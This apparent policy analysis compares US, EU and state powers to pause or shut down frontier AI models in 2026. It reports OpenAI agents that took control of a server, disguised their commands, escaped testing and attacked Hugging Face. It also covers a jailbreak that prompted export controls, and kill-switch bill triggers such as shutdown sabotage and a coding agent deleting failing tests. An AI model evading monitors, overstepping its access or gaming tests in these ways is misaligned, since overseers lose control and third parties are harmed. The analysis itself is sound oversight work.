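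Perez points out that the models' return came in stages and depended on evidence, which existing AI laws almost entirely neglect. That is a merit, but the two sides worked out the terms in private after the models had gone offline, so another developer in the same position would not know what evidence it had to provide.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI wrote that the government had requested the limited release, and that such a process should not become the "long-term default". Officials approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July.

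This delay happened without an order. Perez traces it to voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with the body that later became CAISI. Acting before release also did less damage, because no customer lost a tool already in use and OpenAI could plan for a limited launch.

It is hard to say how voluntary OpenAI's agreement was. Officials made the request while Anthropic's public model was still offline by government order. One person familiar with that order had told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would no longer defy the White House. Officials had a channel for their request under the 2024 agreements, but seeing Anthropic's model taken offline gave OpenAI a strong reason to accept it.

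The review also missed the more immediate danger at OpenAI. While officials were deciding which customers could safely use GPT-5.6, OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym test continue despite the June alert.

### Unpublished criteria

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

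Lutnick's demand for a licence did not strictly contradict this, because the disclaimer applies only to its own section and a later clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. Still, a developer could read on 2 June that the order created no licensing requirement and face one on 12 June. The new threshold was not due until August, and the order does not require anyone to publish it.

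Critics with different politics object to this. ARI, an advocacy group that favours binding federal AI standards, complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly blocks releases on "unspecified criteria". The libertarian Cato Institute warns that a president could use such a power to punish a company for its views, without publishing reasons or meeting any threshold. That worry has some basis in the administration's history with Anthropic. In February the administration had ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology after Anthropic sought to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by the Office of Senator Schiff, accepts that the security concerns may have been real but argues that unpredictable standards can cause wider harm even when an intervention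 is justified.

Cato goes too far in claiming that a company cannot challenge such a decision in court. Anthropic sued over the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court permanently blocked a key designation while an appeals court upheld another. But a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the 18 days the export controls lasted.

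Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who helps lead the White House's Super Intelligence Force, defends broad discretion. In October he told The Information that the government has many tools, including export controls, and that the president will respond urgently when a real problem arises, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS News. The case for this discretion is that officials cannot list every danger in advance. ARI, despite its complaint, concedes that fixed standards will miss some dangers and proposes a temporary emergency power with court review.

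Fixed criteria would have worked poorly for Fable 5. A limit on the model's raw ability would have applied before release, whether or not anyone found a jailbreak. A rule against any jailbreak would have stopped every advanced model. But Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find some jailbreaks, so the type of problem was foreseeable even if Amazon's technique was not. The government lacked an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

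Anthropic has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks. It would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. These companies have an interest in keeping their models available, so a government would need to test the scores itself before relying on them.

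Officials could also have followed a fixed procedure without predicting the danger. A rule could require them to tell the company their reasons for any order and have someone else review it within days. They could still have taken Fable 5 offline that Friday under such a rule.

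## The European Union's powers over general-purpose AI models: a ladder climbed by discretion

The United States had to repurpose export controls to take Anthropic's models offline. The European Union had already included powers over such models in its AI Act of 2024, and those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The Act places the strictest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale.

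The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses these powers mainly through its AI Office. The steps range from an expert warning to removing a model from the market. The Commission can choose whether to take each step and may skip some.

### From an expert warning to a fine

| Step | Who decides | What the Act requires | Deadline for the authority | What the provider may contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
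| Qualified alert (Article 90) | A majority of the scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level | Two weeks for the AI Office to handle it | Nothing specified |
| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission | The information is necessary to check compliance | None | The time allowed, by asking for an extension |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office, after consulting a board of member states | Too little information about compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate | None | The choice of experts |
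| Corrective measure (Article 93) | The Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | None | Nothing specified in the article |
| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission | An intentional or negligent breach | Five years from the conduct, which can restart | The preliminary findings, then the fine in court |

The Commission appointed the scientific panel, which has up to 60 independent experts, on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a formal warning about a model. The panel's rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), require a majority of all members to support the warning, which means 31 people on a full panel. The experts can prepare a warning on their own initiative, but they cannot demand a developer's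 data. At least a third of them must back a request for it, and the AI Office then decides whether the request is justified.

Within two weeks of receiving a complete alert, the Office must decide whether to use its powers. It can meet this deadline by closing the alert without further action. It can also delay the start of the two weeks by asking the panel for more information.

The Commission can ask a developer for documents without first receiving an alert. *Article 91* lets it set the deadline for a reply. The developer may ask for an extension under the procedural rules the Commission adopted in July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

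Under *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with certain duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although these are called requests, a provider that ignores one can face a fine. The Commission may ask for risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal. Its wording therefore makes the most drastic measure easier to request than a milder one, although a court would probably expect the Commission to explain why a milder one was not enough. The article gives the provider no specific right to object, but *Section 5*, law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to this part of the Act, lists a separate Article 94 on procedural rights.

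Withdrawal and recall also apply to the market, so they would take a model away from customers but wouldn't necessarily stop the developer's own staff from running agents on it. An order to reduce the risk would work better for agents inside the company, but the Commission has to complete an evaluation before it can request one.

The July rules contain a faster route for urgent risks of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. In such cases, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight, but danger without an apparent breach is not enough. A provider might argue that the Commission cannot create this power in procedural rules, since neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions it.

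The maximum fine under *Article 101* is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A fine for past conduct doesn't stop a model, but the prospect of one gives providers a reason to comply with the Commission's earlier requests.

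### How outside experts supply missing knowledge

*Article 92* gives authorities a way to examine a system they do not understand. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so and demand access for them, including to source code. The July rules extend this access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. They can have as much access as the company's own employees, and the Commission may require the provider to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators looked at. If the Act covers the model, an expert could see far more than METR and Redwood did at OpenAI in August.

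An expert with every permission an employee has would still have to learn which agents are running and what depends on them. People who have recently worked with developers would learn this fastest. But before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts that person has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects against conflicts of interest and may also rule out some of the people who could do the evaluation quickly. The provider can object to an expert, but the rules don't require the evaluation to pause while the Commission considers the objection.

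Neither Article 92 nor the July rules sets a deadline for starting or finishing an evaluation. The AI Office has to consult the member states' board. The Commission then has to find an expert, issue a decision specifying the access required and give the provider time to supply it. The Commission can shorten this process by appointing a member of the scientific panel directly or by keeping a standing list of experts.

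Even so, a thorough evaluation would probably take weeks or longer, based on METR's estimate for OpenAI. It could help decide whether a developer is ready to restart its agents, but could hardly interrupt an attack that spreads within hours, as the one on Hugging Face did.

The Commission could respond faster only if it knew the system before anything went wrong. The July rules allow for providers to share information in real time or close to it, by a method the Commission defines. Such a feed could reveal an outage at once if somebody at the AI Office was watching and the feed did not depend on the failed software.

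### Fixed reporting times for developers

Developers have much firmer deadlines. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet their duties under the Act. The Code is voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

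The Code's safety and security chapter requires an initial report to the AI Office within these times:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Latest time for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
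| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The Code allows exceptions in "exceptional circumstances". The initial report must cover what happened, whom it harmed and what the developer is doing about it, while root-cause analysis can come later. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

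These provisions set no deadline for the AI Office to act on a report. The developer must meet reporting deadlines, but the authority decides when to act, except for two-week limits on handling an alert and a panel request for data. Other time limits on the Commission, such as the 21 days for a provider's reply, protect the company from hasty punishment.

It makes sense to treat reports and withdrawals differently. A rule can require a report without anyone knowing much about the case, because a report takes little effort and a mistaken one does little damage. A mistaken withdrawal, however, could cut off thousands of customers.

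But open-ended discretion also makes it easy for the Commission not to act. An EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions with the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. Bloomberg does not report that this has slowed the Commission, but if that happened, these articles of the law would not require officials to explain the delay.

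### What the Commission has used since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

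On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, convened the scientific panel and spoke about incidents in which developers had lost control of agents. By 14 October she had disclosed that the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office had found the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient. Punto Informatico writes that the Office acted on the panel's advice. Unlike informal advice, a qualified alert needs a majority vote and starts the two-week deadline.

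The reports leave it unclear whether Virkkunen meant the August requests or new ones. Bloomberg dates the questions about the incidents to October. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* says each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November, 114 days after the Commission's powers took effect.

In early December, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Unnamed sources said it planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. In its two most prominent cases, the Commission had requested information but had not reported an evaluation or a corrective measure. The spokesperson's statement does not rule out either step for another developer.

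The July attack was long over by then, so there was time for a careful inquiry. But OpenAI alone had decided what to pause after its September incident, and formal proceedings could lead to a fine without changing who makes such decisions.

The Commission may also lack authority over some of the models involved. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the agent incidents. Some argue that it does not apply to models still in testing, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

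People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code gives this broader reading some support. Signatories agree to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, and the Code's definition of "use" includes use by the developer. If the official's narrower reading prevails, the Commission could not act until agents escaped, even if there were warning signs during a test, when the agents would be easiest to stop.

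### An invented case: ten days without monitoring

Suppose a provider sells a systemic-risk model in the EU and also runs 2,000 agents on it internally. The software that screens the agents fails on 1 March. By 11 March the engineers have not repaired it, the agents are still working, and nobody knows of any harm.

None of the Code's reporting periods has started, because each depends on a serious incident. The provider may have other duties to repair its safeguards, but it does not have to file an incident report. An agent might have broken into a hospital's computers on 5 March without anyone noticing, because the software that failed was supposed to detect such activity. If the provider discovered the break-in on 20 March, it would have until 25 March to report it.

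An employee might report the outage to the AI Office through its whistleblower channel. Suppose an engineer does so on 11 March. The Office asks the provider for information that day and gives it a week to reply. It finds the answers insufficient, takes five days to consult the board and appoint a panel member as its expert, and gives the provider another five days to provide access. The expert finishes a quick evaluation in two weeks.

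On 11 April, 41 days after the outage began, the Commission could then ask the provider to restore the screening or pause the agents. This timeline is optimistic, and no rule would hold the Commission to it. The Commission could save a week by going straight to an evaluation, which the Act allows when the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk. An alert might not be faster. If 31 panel members agreed on one by 18 March, the Office would have until 1 April to decide what, if anything, to do.

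The Commission could issue an interim order within a day or two. It would need evidence that running unscreened agents breached the provider's duties and risked serious damage. If the order only took the model off the market, customers would lose access while the 2,000 agents kept running inside the company.

A better order would suspend the agents until the provider had shown that the screening worked and had checked what the agents did during the outage. The July rules do not limit interim measures to market bans, so the Commission could try this, although the dispute over internal use would give the provider grounds for a challenge. Officials would not have to operate the agents, but they would need to know that the agents existed and whether interrupting any of them would be dangerous. In the first days, they would depend on the provider for this information.

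The Commission could also decide on 11 March to let the engineers keep trying. It would have no deadline for reconsidering, even if the screening stayed down for a hundred days.

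## American reporting deadlines and emergency shutdown proposals

Some American states set deadlines for AI developers to report serious incidents, but the officials who receive the reports have no dedicated power to stop a model. Since July 2026, members of Congress and California's government have proposed creating one. The proposals differ in who may order a shutdown and what that official must first establish. None had become law by the end of November.

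### What state laws already require

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Under the reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

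The report can be brief. It must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in plain words and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public may report incidents too, although the Office has to review only the developers' reports.

The Office may then pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, after considering trade secrets and security. From 2027 it must also produce a yearly summary without company names. The reporting section does not authorize the Office to order a repair or halt a model. Perez found the same gap in other state AI laws.

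The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires developers to report few incidents. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis by the California State Assembly puts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

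New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites the California and New York measures and Illinois's SB 315 as signs of a growing consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, which are their written plans for managing severe risks.

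Developers may also doubt whether they have to report an incident at all, and a shorter deadline does not help if they believe they don't. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives an example from Europe. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, an online library of code, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the breach of the Australian health portal. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty is part of the reason.

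### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a shutdown bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so at least that version predates public knowledge of OpenAI's role. This may explain why the bill fits the attack poorly.

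The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The department would act through its cybersecurity agency and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

The bill covers a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, offers it to outsiders, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Developers often replace their leading models, and a model released this year earned nothing last year, so a literal reading of the revenue test would exempt the newest systems. The department could fix this when it updates the definitions, which it must do within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

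An order would require the department to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, which means any of the following:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

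Only the second includes a number. The others let officials act before anyone suffers harm, but applying them would require judging what a model was concealing or which goals its developer intended. The last is also very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is pursuing a goal nobody intended, so the bill, read literally, would require the company to report it within 15 days.

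The power is also narrow because the department can't issue an order until an incident has happened. The text doesn't allow an order based on risk alone, although Anadolu Agency describes the bill as also covering systems that pose a risk of catastrophic harm. If engineers learned that an agent would probably escape next week, the department would have to wait. The bill also excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or "other structured testing".

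Any order must be proportionate to the incident. The department could order a company to suspend certain accounts, cut off all users, stop the model from producing output or shut it down. The bill also lists milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. The department only has to consider making companies prepare for these milder steps, so its final rules could leave them out.

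The company would carry out the order itself, so no official would need to know how to operate the model. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practical and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an inspection or some other forensic review. Verifying compliance would take much more knowledge than giving the order. OpenAI needed nine days in July to find and shut down every version of its research model, and an inspector would have to know where to look for a copy that the company had missed.

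A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, which remains in force meanwhile. The department has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so the company would have its answer within a week of receiving the order. It could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and does not specify what the company must show to restart the model.

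Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. But a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. If the defect is in the shutdown mechanism, the company could spend a month running a model it cannot reliably stop, without penalty. The bill does not require the company to suspend the model during the repair.

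### California's proposed shutdown power

On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations from California's Government Operations Agency. The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The proposals include setting mandatory safety standards, requiring independent testing throughout a model's life and giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

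Under California's proposal, officials could order an emergency shutdown of an AI model only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans will lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites an Anadolu report. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the proposal would let officials act before an incident. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it while the case continued.

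The developer would get the first chance to contain the danger. CalMatters reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to act. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *California moves to wrest the AI off switch from companies*, says it would also apply when a company is unable to act. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, order a full shutdown only as a last resort, and lift the order once the imminent danger has passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

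Lifting the order once the danger has passed is better than leaving it open-ended, but someone still has to recognise when the danger has passed. OpenAI failed to do so when it resumed testing on 7 July. The proposed independent testing could help, especially since the testers would give regulators their unredacted findings.

Under the report's proposals, developers would also write containment plans with their cloud providers, covering how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent specialists would regularly test these plans, including whether a model can resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. This goes further than the Kill Switch Act, which requires companies to have the technical ability to stop a model but doesn't require an outsider to test it. An order to the original developer would not shut down copies already running on independent outside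 servers, which, according to Al Bayan, the report acknowledges are hard to disable.

The deadline for reporting a critical incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and the deadline for imminent catastrophic risks would be 24 hours. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. These changes need legislation, which lawmakers can introduce from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

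### The FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and Anthropic's outline

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed in July to give the emergency power to the Commerce Secretary. Their bill is the most explicit about unreleased models. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the Secretary could suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could issue a provisional order sooner, based on a preliminary determination.

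Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk of a model causing more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident, according to PolicyRisk. Breaching an emergency order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful breach up to ten years in prison.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* would require developers to report any loss of control of a model, without SB 53's requirement of death or injury. They would also have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, whether or not anyone is harmed. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, notes that the sponsors cut the reporting time from 15 days in an earlier draft to 72 hours. It also criticises the bill for giving officials a lot of information but letting them act only on large events. Even after a developer reported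 a loss of control, the Secretary would have to find an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage before issuing an emergency order.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill. The revision would keep state laws that give more protection, whereas the July bill would bar states from adding obligations in several areas. It also adds an Office of AI Security and civil penalties for near misses, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the revised text had not been released. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July version as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

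Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on the same day. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the legal text, so it was undecided how much evidence an order would need.

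In October, Anthropic showed lawmakers its own draft bill, which would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Critics accused the company of dictating an acceptable number of deaths. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader outline that includes government authority to block models judged unsafe after independent testing.

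Amodei also suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build an even more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Unlike the reporting deadlines, this waiting period would delay the developer's own work. It would apply whether or not anything had gone wrong, and its value would depend on what evaluators did during that time. Representative Greg Casar considers slower development insufficient and wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

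Lieu hopes to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January, but in late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. His party will control the next House, where he will hold the party's fourth-ranking post. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin sees some signs that kill switches and mandatory incident reporting could attract majorities of that size, but he is less sure about these than about other measures.

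### Where each rule uses time, a threshold or judgement

| Law or proposal | What sets it off | Type of trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident | Time | Report due |
| SB 53 | 24 hours after discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Time, after a judgement about the risk | Disclosure due |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Time | Report due |
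| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days after becoming aware of a covered incident | Time | Report due |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 10 deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended conduct | Threshold | The department may issue an order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Sabotage of a shutdown, concealment or loss of control | Judgement | The department may issue an order |
| California report | 48 hours for a critical incident, 24 for an imminent catastrophic risk | Time | Report due |
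| California report | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Judgement | The state may order a shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | 72 hours for a critical safety incident | Time | Report due |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Finding of an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Judgement about a threshold | Commerce may suspend or restrict the model |
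| SAFE AI Act outline | Serious and immediate danger | Judgement | Officials may stop the model |
| Amodei's outline | 60 to 90 days after a powerful new model is ready | Time | The developer may use it to build a successor |

Developers must meet the reporting deadlines, but officials do not have to use the shutdown powers. Even at its threshold of 10 deaths, the Kill Switch Act permits an order but does not require one. None of these proposals requires a model to stop because a repair is late or because an official has failed to decide.

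The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 deaths also requires officials to predict what a model will do, because it applies to an imminent risk. The number is little help in making that prediction. The Kill Switch Act's threshold of 10 applies to deaths that have happened, which officials can count once they know the cause.

### The July 2026 incident as a test

Suppose each rule had been in force when OpenAI's agents began to escape. Each reporting deadline would have depended on which of OpenAI's discoveries started it:

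| What OpenAI discovered | Due after 48 hours | Due after 72 hours | Due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: agents exchanging messages through a server | 29 June | 30 June | 12 July, the second day of the attack |
| 5 July: agents had gained control of the server | 7 July, the day tests resumed | 8 July, the day agents returned to the internet | 20 July |
| 20 July: agents had attacked Hugging Face | 22 July | 23 July | 4 August |

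The cut from 15 days to 48 hours could therefore have mattered a great deal. A report due on 29 June would have given officials 12 days before the attack, and one due on 7 July would have given them four. But the shorter deadline helps only if the law requires those early discoveries to be reported.

SB 53 probably does not require a report of the incident. No account of the incident reports a death or injury, so the loss of control would not have counted. The best argument for requiring a report is that some agents engaged in deception by disguising the commands they ran. OpenAI could answer that this did not show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Changing the deadline to 48 hours without changing the definition of a reportable incident would have brought no report in June.

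The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty fits better, because agents that seize administrator control of a server have arguably escaped their developer's control, even if nobody is hurt. On that reading, a report would have been due on 8 July. The case for 27 June is weaker, since responders then saw only agents exchanging messages.

The shutdown powers give less certain results:

| Proposal | Would the facts have allowed an order? | Earliest plausible day |
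|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Only if conduct outside the test environment falls outside the testing exclusion, and then perhaps only for the model OpenAI offered to customers | 8 July |
| California report | Possibly, as a serious risk of losing control, if OpenAI refused or was unable to contain it | 5 July |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Doubtful, because officials would have needed to find an imminent risk of mass death or $1 billion in damage | No clear day |
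| SAFE AI Act outline | Possibly, if breaking into another company counts as a serious and immediate danger | 11 July |

Anadolu Agency concludes that the attack would not necessarily have triggered the Kill Switch Act, because it arose during an evaluation. The bill's exclusion for red-teaming might not apply, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Because OpenAI did not sell the research model behind most of the attack, an order might have covered only the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. It might not have covered even those, since GPT-5.6 Sol had earned nothing in 2025.

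The May sightings fit the testing rule better, because those agents were in training. Reaching the internet without permission could count as pursuing an unintended goal. But the bill would cover the system only if OpenAI was already offering it to customers.

OpenAI took the server offline and repaired it on 5 July, so the problem would have looked contained. To use California's power to order a longer shutdown, an official would have had to know that the repair was inadequate. After 20 July, OpenAI was already shutting the models down, so the state would have met little resistance, but it could still have sent someone to check that no copies remained.

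All of these dates hold only if officials had the facts. Without an earlier report or somebody inside the company, they would have learned of OpenAI's role only when the public did, on 21 July.

### Objections to an emergency power

Bureau of AI, a site on AI risk management, objects that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" depend on judgement rather than measurement. Without clearer criteria, officials would have to decide under pressure what evidence is enough. The governor's full report is somewhat more specific than the announcement that Bureau of AI criticises, but "compelling evidence" still leaves many cases undecided.

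More detailed triggers would give developers better warning but would also miss cases, as the Kill Switch Act does by excluding testing. A sensible compromise would list a few observable events, such as an agent leaving its test environment or someone disabling a monitor, and keep a general standard for dangers nobody foresaw. The listed events could lead to a temporary pause of the affected agents, while an official would need stronger evidence to shut down a whole model.

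Officials could also abuse the power. The Cato Institute is concerned that a president might punish a company for its views, and this concern applies to any shutdown law that relies on the government's own finding of danger. The Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress on each order but sets no deadline. The department that gave the order would rule on the first appeal. A court could still overturn the order, though perhaps too late to help the company.

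An expiry date would give better protection. If orders lapsed after seven days unless officials renewed them with written reasons, the government would have had to explain its June order against Anthropic by 19 June. A dangerous model could return because an agency missed the deadline, so officials should be able to renew an order quickly when the evidence is good. The federal limit of sixty days on some environmental orders shows that emergency powers can have an end date, but a limit that long would not have affected the Anthropic order, which lasted 18 days.

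The Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the jailbreak that prompted the June order, since Amazon's researchers found it by testing the model's safeguards. But the bill would not stop officials from using export controls again. A law meant to prevent arbitrary shutdowns would also have to limit existing powers such as export controls, or at least require the same reasons and review when officials use them against an AI model.

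Even honest officials will sometimes stop a safe system, which is a strong reason for California's rule on the least restrictive measure and for letting a developer ask a court to suspend an order. But court proceedings take time, and the July attack spread within hours. A judge who suspended an order because the evidence was incomplete could allow such an attack to continue. For the first day or two, it seems better to keep the order in force but narrow, for example by stopping one test while customers continue to use the model.

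A shutdown can also harm people who had nothing to do with the original problem. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Kill Switch Act raises concerns about business continuity. To address them, the bill would have the department consider backup systems, earlier versions of a model and the risk to critical infrastructure. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort urgent messages from patients. Switching to an earlier version protects patients only if the hospital has checked that its software works with that version, or if staff can take over the sorting.

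Officials are unlikely to discover such dependencies during an emergency, and the developer may not know them either. Bureau of AI recommends that companies record who can disable each important system, how long it takes and what breaks, and then practise disabling them. Regular drills would give an intervener some of the operating knowledge it lacks. The hospital's staff would also need to practise working without the model.

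## Embedded evaluators and where their warnings go

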